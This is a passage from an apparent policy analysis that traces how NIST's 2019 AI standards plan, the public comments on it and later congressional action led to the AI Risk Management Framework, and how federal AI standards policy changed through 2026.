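NIST responded in a similar way when Philip Ashlock of GSA complained that the draft did not identify "specific horizontal or vertical areas for prioritization". It copied those words into the Standards Coordinator's list of duties, acknowledging the gap but leaving the Coordinator to fill it.

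MITRE made the broadest criticism of this kind, calling most of the recommended actions "very generic, almost philosophical". It also complained that the section on which AI standards were needed left the question unanswered. It proposed marking each area as adequately covered, inadequately covered or without standards, but NIST kept the simpler marks. Joshua Fuehrer, a GSA employee, wanted to replace the vague instruction to "grow a cadre" with a $100 million investment in recruiting and retraining staff. NIST kept the instruction and did not add the funding.

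Several other specific proposals fared no better:

- CSET wanted a National AI Testbed, where researchers could share sensitive data and safely study models with potentially dangerous uses. The final plan recommends testbeds only in general terms.
- ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2019) sought a commitment to balanced licensing of patents that companies must use to follow a standard. NIST made no such commitment.
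- Booz Allen Hamilton wanted standards requiring developers to build audit records into AI systems, including the model's version and the source of its training data. NIST continued to recommend auditing tools without requiring built-in records.
- SIIA wanted NIST to give priority to auditing tools for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment. NIST borrowed its language about the risks of "particular sectors and applications" but did not name either use.

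NIST had good reasons for some of these refusals, since it is not a regulator and had no budget to give other agencies. But it could at least have proposed a testbed. The comments improved the plan's wording and filled some gaps, but the proposed government commitments stayed about as loose as before.

### Reactions after publication

Law firms described the final plan to their clients without taking much of a position on it. The public policy specialist Christina Barone and colleagues at Akin Gump reported its call for deeper federal engagement and noted the broad public input, but neither endorsed nor criticized the plan.

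Inside Global Tech's *AI Update NIST Releases Its Plan to Develop AI Standards* (2019), a post on another law firm's blog, also summarised the plan. It said that the plan "incorporates" the comments of over 40 organisations, which overstates their influence, since NIST turned down many requests. It then quoted NIST on the need for consistent standards to "enable market competition" and "preclude barriers to trade". Those phrases came from the U.S. Chamber Technology Engagement Center's letter of July 19.

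## How did Congress respond, and did the plan lead to the AI Risk Management Framework?

The clearest response from Congress came in July 2020 in House Report 116-455, which explains a spending bill for fiscal 2021. In it, the House Appropriations Committee, which recommends NIST's funding, commended NIST for completing the plan and encouraged it to carry out the recommendations "as appropriate". The committee also told NIST to develop a career path that rewards federal staff for expertise in AI standards, and to study the standards strategies of foreign governments and standards bodies.

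Both instructions repeat recommendations in the plan. The career path recommendation began as a comment from an FDA employee, about a year before a congressional committee made it an instruction.

The committee also asked for a progress report on the plan. It presumably meant to require the report within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but it wrote "no less than 180 days", which sets a minimum wait. According to NIST, a separate instruction on AI talent in the same House report said "no later than". Trump signed the spending act on December 27, 2020, and NIST responded to both instructions on March 1, 2022. Its response on AI talent was about eight months late, and NIST still had no career path to report.

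Agencies normally follow instructions in a committee report, although they are not law. Elsewhere in the report, the committee reminded the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another Commerce Department agency, that respecting such language was a "long-standing practice". The committee recommended at least $10 million more for NIST's AI research than in 2020, but did not set any of this aside for sending experts to standards committees, the plan's main concern.

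### The proposal for a framework

In a separate paragraph, the committee told NIST to use part of the new money to start work on a framework for managing AI risks. Such a framework is guidance that helps an organisation find, assess and reduce risks, but it is not a technical standard in the plan's sense because no standards body approves it. NIST was to bring companies and other interested groups together, work out the steps needed and set a timeline within 180 days.

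The plan did not include a risk management framework. NIST had listed risk management among the subjects that needed more research before committees could write good standards. BSA proposed a framework in its July 2019 comment on the draft. It pointed out that a single standard or benchmark reduces a particular risk at one stage of an AI system's life, such as building its training data or testing it. BSA wanted NIST to convene a process to write an "AI Lifecycle Risk Management Framework", organised by stage, in which designers and users could look up the existing standards, tools and practices for each stage. NIST left the proposal out of the final plan.

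The idea reached Congress within eight months. In March 2020 Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The bill, the U.S. House's *HR 6216* (2020), gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework. BSA endorsed the bill and specifically praised the framework in a statement from Christian Troncoso, who had also signed BSA's comment to NIST. The House Science Committee Democrats' web page *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) includes similar praise from IBM and Workday, both BSA members. Amazon and ITI supported the bill without mentioning the framework.

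BSA then lobbied for the framework in two other bills. On June 1, 2020, BSA (2020) announced that it had joined ITI, the U.S. Chamber Technology Engagement Center and two other trade groups in a letter to House appropriators. In the letter, posted on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce website, the groups requested report language directing NIST to begin developing an AI risk management framework. The appropriators included such language about six weeks later. In September, BSA (2020) led another joint letter, asking the committees writing the annual defence bill to include the National AI Initiative Act's provisions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2020).

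Congress used section 5301 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 to require NIST to develop the framework. The act became law on January 1, 2021. As a legal mandate, the requirement was stronger than the instruction in the House report.

The sequence of events makes it likely that BSA and its allies helped get the framework into law, but they may not have been the only source of the idea. The June letter supported proposals that two House members, Brenda Lawrence and Will Hurd, had already made. BSA's statements do not establish whether it contributed to those proposals or to the wording of the Science Committee's bill.

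### The 2014 model

BSA's comment and section 5301 both use the list "standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures, and processes". This overlap doesn't show that Congress copied BSA, because the same list appears in the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014*. That act, which became law in December 2014, gave a statutory basis to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its voluntary guidance on protecting computer systems.

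Other phrases suggest that Congress used the 2014 law directly. Both laws require NIST to incorporate "voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices" and to align its work with international standards, and both forbid it from requiring specific technology products or services. BSA's proposal contains none of these provisions. BSA kept the 2014 law's terms "consensus-based" and "cost-effectively" in describing what the framework should contain, but Congress used neither in its instructions for the AI framework. The shared list is therefore poor evidence of BSA's influence, and the lobbying record is much better.

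Congress also changed the Science Committee's wording before the provision became law. The March 2020 bill called for ways of mitigating risks "to" AI systems, but section 5301, now in the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021), refers to risks "from" AI systems. The original wording would fit a framework for protecting software against attack, while the enacted wording clearly covers harm the software does to others, such as the pedestrian hit by an autonomous car.

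Besides covering the framework, Section 5301 requires NIST to take part in writing AI standards to "ensure" that they promote trustworthy systems. NIST cannot ensure what a committee decides, a problem that Trump's 2019 order also had. Congress also gave NIST a year to develop best practices for describing training data, including where the data came from, which uses are authorised and which populations are missing. NIST had asked for similar descriptions in the plan.

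Congress authorised about $391 million over five years for all this work. An authorisation only permits later spending, but the plan had come with no money. In 2022 Congress went further and directed NIST to establish testbeds for trustworthy AI, much as CSET had proposed in 2019.

### What NIST said about the plan

NIST began its public work on the AI RMF with a request for information, published in the Federal Register (2021) on July 29, 2021, about a month after the House committee's 180-day deadline. In the request, NIST wrote that Congress had "directed" it to develop the framework, citing the House report and section 5301. It described the work as "consistent with" the plan, which it cited in a footnote, and with the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created.

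The plan was compatible with a framework but did not require one. NIST published the finished framework on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the 2020 act's two-year deadline. In the executive summary of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST again credits the act with directing the work. It lists the plan, along with the act and the commission's recommendations, as a basis for its wider AI efforts.

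NIST blurred this distinction in its March 2022 report to Congress on the plan. The report listed section 5301, which ordered NIST to write a framework, among the actions taken to implement the plan's first recommendation, on knowledge and coordination. But Congress had taken that action, and the recommendation did not mention a framework.

NIST also said in the request for information that it would model its approach on the open process it had used for the Cybersecurity Framework and a similar privacy framework. It did not present the 2019 consultation as a model. NIST wanted guidance that was "prioritized, flexible, risk-based, outcome-focused, and cost-effective", wording close to the 2014 law's description of the cybersecurity work.

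NIST was also more open about what it did not know. It wrote that defining trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways" was still a work in progress, an admission similar to one it had removed from the draft plan in 2019. It expected some aspects of trustworthiness to be too undeveloped for the framework's first version, so it planned to keep updating the document.

### How the list of characteristics changed

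Comparing the plan's and the framework's lists of what makes AI trustworthy is the best way to test whether the plan influenced the framework's content. The first column below uses the longer of the two lists in the final plan, and the second uses the qualities Congress told NIST to define in the framework. In the request for information, NIST separated "characteristics" of a system from "principles" to follow when building and using it.

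| Quality | Final plan (2019) | Section 5301 (2021) | Request for information (2021) | AI RMF 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security, explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resilience | Yes | No | Yes, with security | Yes, with security |
| Accountability | Yes | No | As a principle | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | No | Yes | Not listed separately |
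| Objectivity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managing bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fairness |
| Fairness | No | Yes | As a principle | Yes |
| Transparency | No | Yes | As a principle | Yes |
| Interpretability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validity or validation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robustness | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Verification, ethics | No | Yes | No | No |

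The statute includes every quality in AI RMF 1.0 that is missing from the plan's list. Privacy is the most striking case, because NIST had dropped it after the draft plan. By 2021 the list no longer included objectivity, and it named bias and fairness. NIST had been researching bias since the plan came out, so it might have made some of these changes anyway, but after January 2021 the law required it to define these terms.

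Reliability, resilience and accountability are in the plan's list and the framework but not in the statute's list. NIST may have taken them directly from the 2019 plan, but they also appear in an order on trustworthy AI in the federal government that Trump signed in December 2020. The order set principles for agencies' own use of AI, and NIST wrote on its website that it reflected those principles in the AI RMF. The overlap with the plan therefore doesn't show which document NIST's staff used.

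NIST also drew on international sources, adapting the framework's definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology. It took its definition of "AI actors", the people and organisations involved in a system's life cycle, from the OECD. This fits the plan's advice to use existing standards where they suit. Congress had also required NIST to align the framework with international standards where appropriate.

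NIST then revised the framework through three workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts. This gave outsiders far more time to influence the text than they had with the plan.

### How much credit the plan deserves

The plan probably did not cause the AI RMF. Congress had a tested model in the 2014 cybersecurity law, and companies were asking for an AI version. In its comment on the draft plan, BSA noted that it had used an earlier submission to recommend managing risk across an AI system's life. BSA could have taken the idea to Congress even if NIST had never written a plan.

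The plan helped in smaller ways. The consultation gave BSA an early chance to make its proposal. The House committee described the framework's purpose using the plan's phrase "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", which came from Trump's order. When Congress ordered the framework, NIST staff could also draw on the agency's research on bias and explainability, some of which it had undertaken in response to the plan.

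The AI RMF was also a different kind of document from the standards the plan was meant to encourage. It describes four functions for organisations to carry out, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" applies to an organisation's risk management as a whole, while the other three can be applied to a particular system. In 2024 a House task force on AI concluded that the framework set only a theoretical baseline and "is not a standards document". A hospital could use the AI RMF to decide that it needs an accuracy test for its X-ray software, but it would still have to find or develop the test.

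### Federal policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, NIST published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, after President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed it to work on global engagement. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists the topics NIST considered both urgent and ready for standards. They include terminology, testing methods, transparency about data, ways of tracing the origin of digital content, and plans for responding to incidents. As in 2019, NIST thought explainability needed more scientific work.

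Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered a review of actions taken under it that might conflict with his own AI policy. The rescission did not itself withdraw NIST's 2024 plan, but it removed the presidential instruction behind the plan and left its standing unclear. Executive Order 13859, which called for the 2019 plan, appears to remain in force, since a NIST web page updated in March 2026 lists both orders and marks only Biden's as rescinded.

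The AI RMF also remained in place after the change of administration, though NIST is revising it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March 2026, lists the task, and in August NIST's website still described the revision as in progress.

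Section 5301 limits NIST's freedom in making the revision the White House requested, because it still requires the framework to establish common definitions for fairness, bias and ethics. NIST can delete a reference to diversity programmes without breaking that law, but it would find it harder to justify a framework that no longer covered bias.

Responsibility for standards within NIST has also changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up at NIST in 2023, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It mainly tests advanced American and foreign models. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January hearing, Lutnick also told CAISI to work with NIST on guidelines and to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

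This goes well beyond the leadership that NIST sought in 2019, and it is hard to reconcile with the balance of interests that Circular A-119 expects of standards bodies. Other countries' delegates have little reason to accept a standard if they think its purpose is to secure American dominance. CAISI also had no statute of its own at the time of the hearing, though the American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was planning a bill to formalise the centre.

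The government has meanwhile given NIST work outside the open committees at the centre of the 2019 plan. The AI Action Plan called for agencies, including NIST and CAISI, to create technical standards for high-security data centres. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that directed the Commerce Secretary, working through NIST's director, to help develop classified benchmarks. The National Security Agency will use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers may then voluntarily give the government early access to those models, since the order rules out licensing. There are good security reasons for keeping the tests secret, but secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking them or using them to compare systems,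 which was NIST's purpose for benchmarks in 2019.
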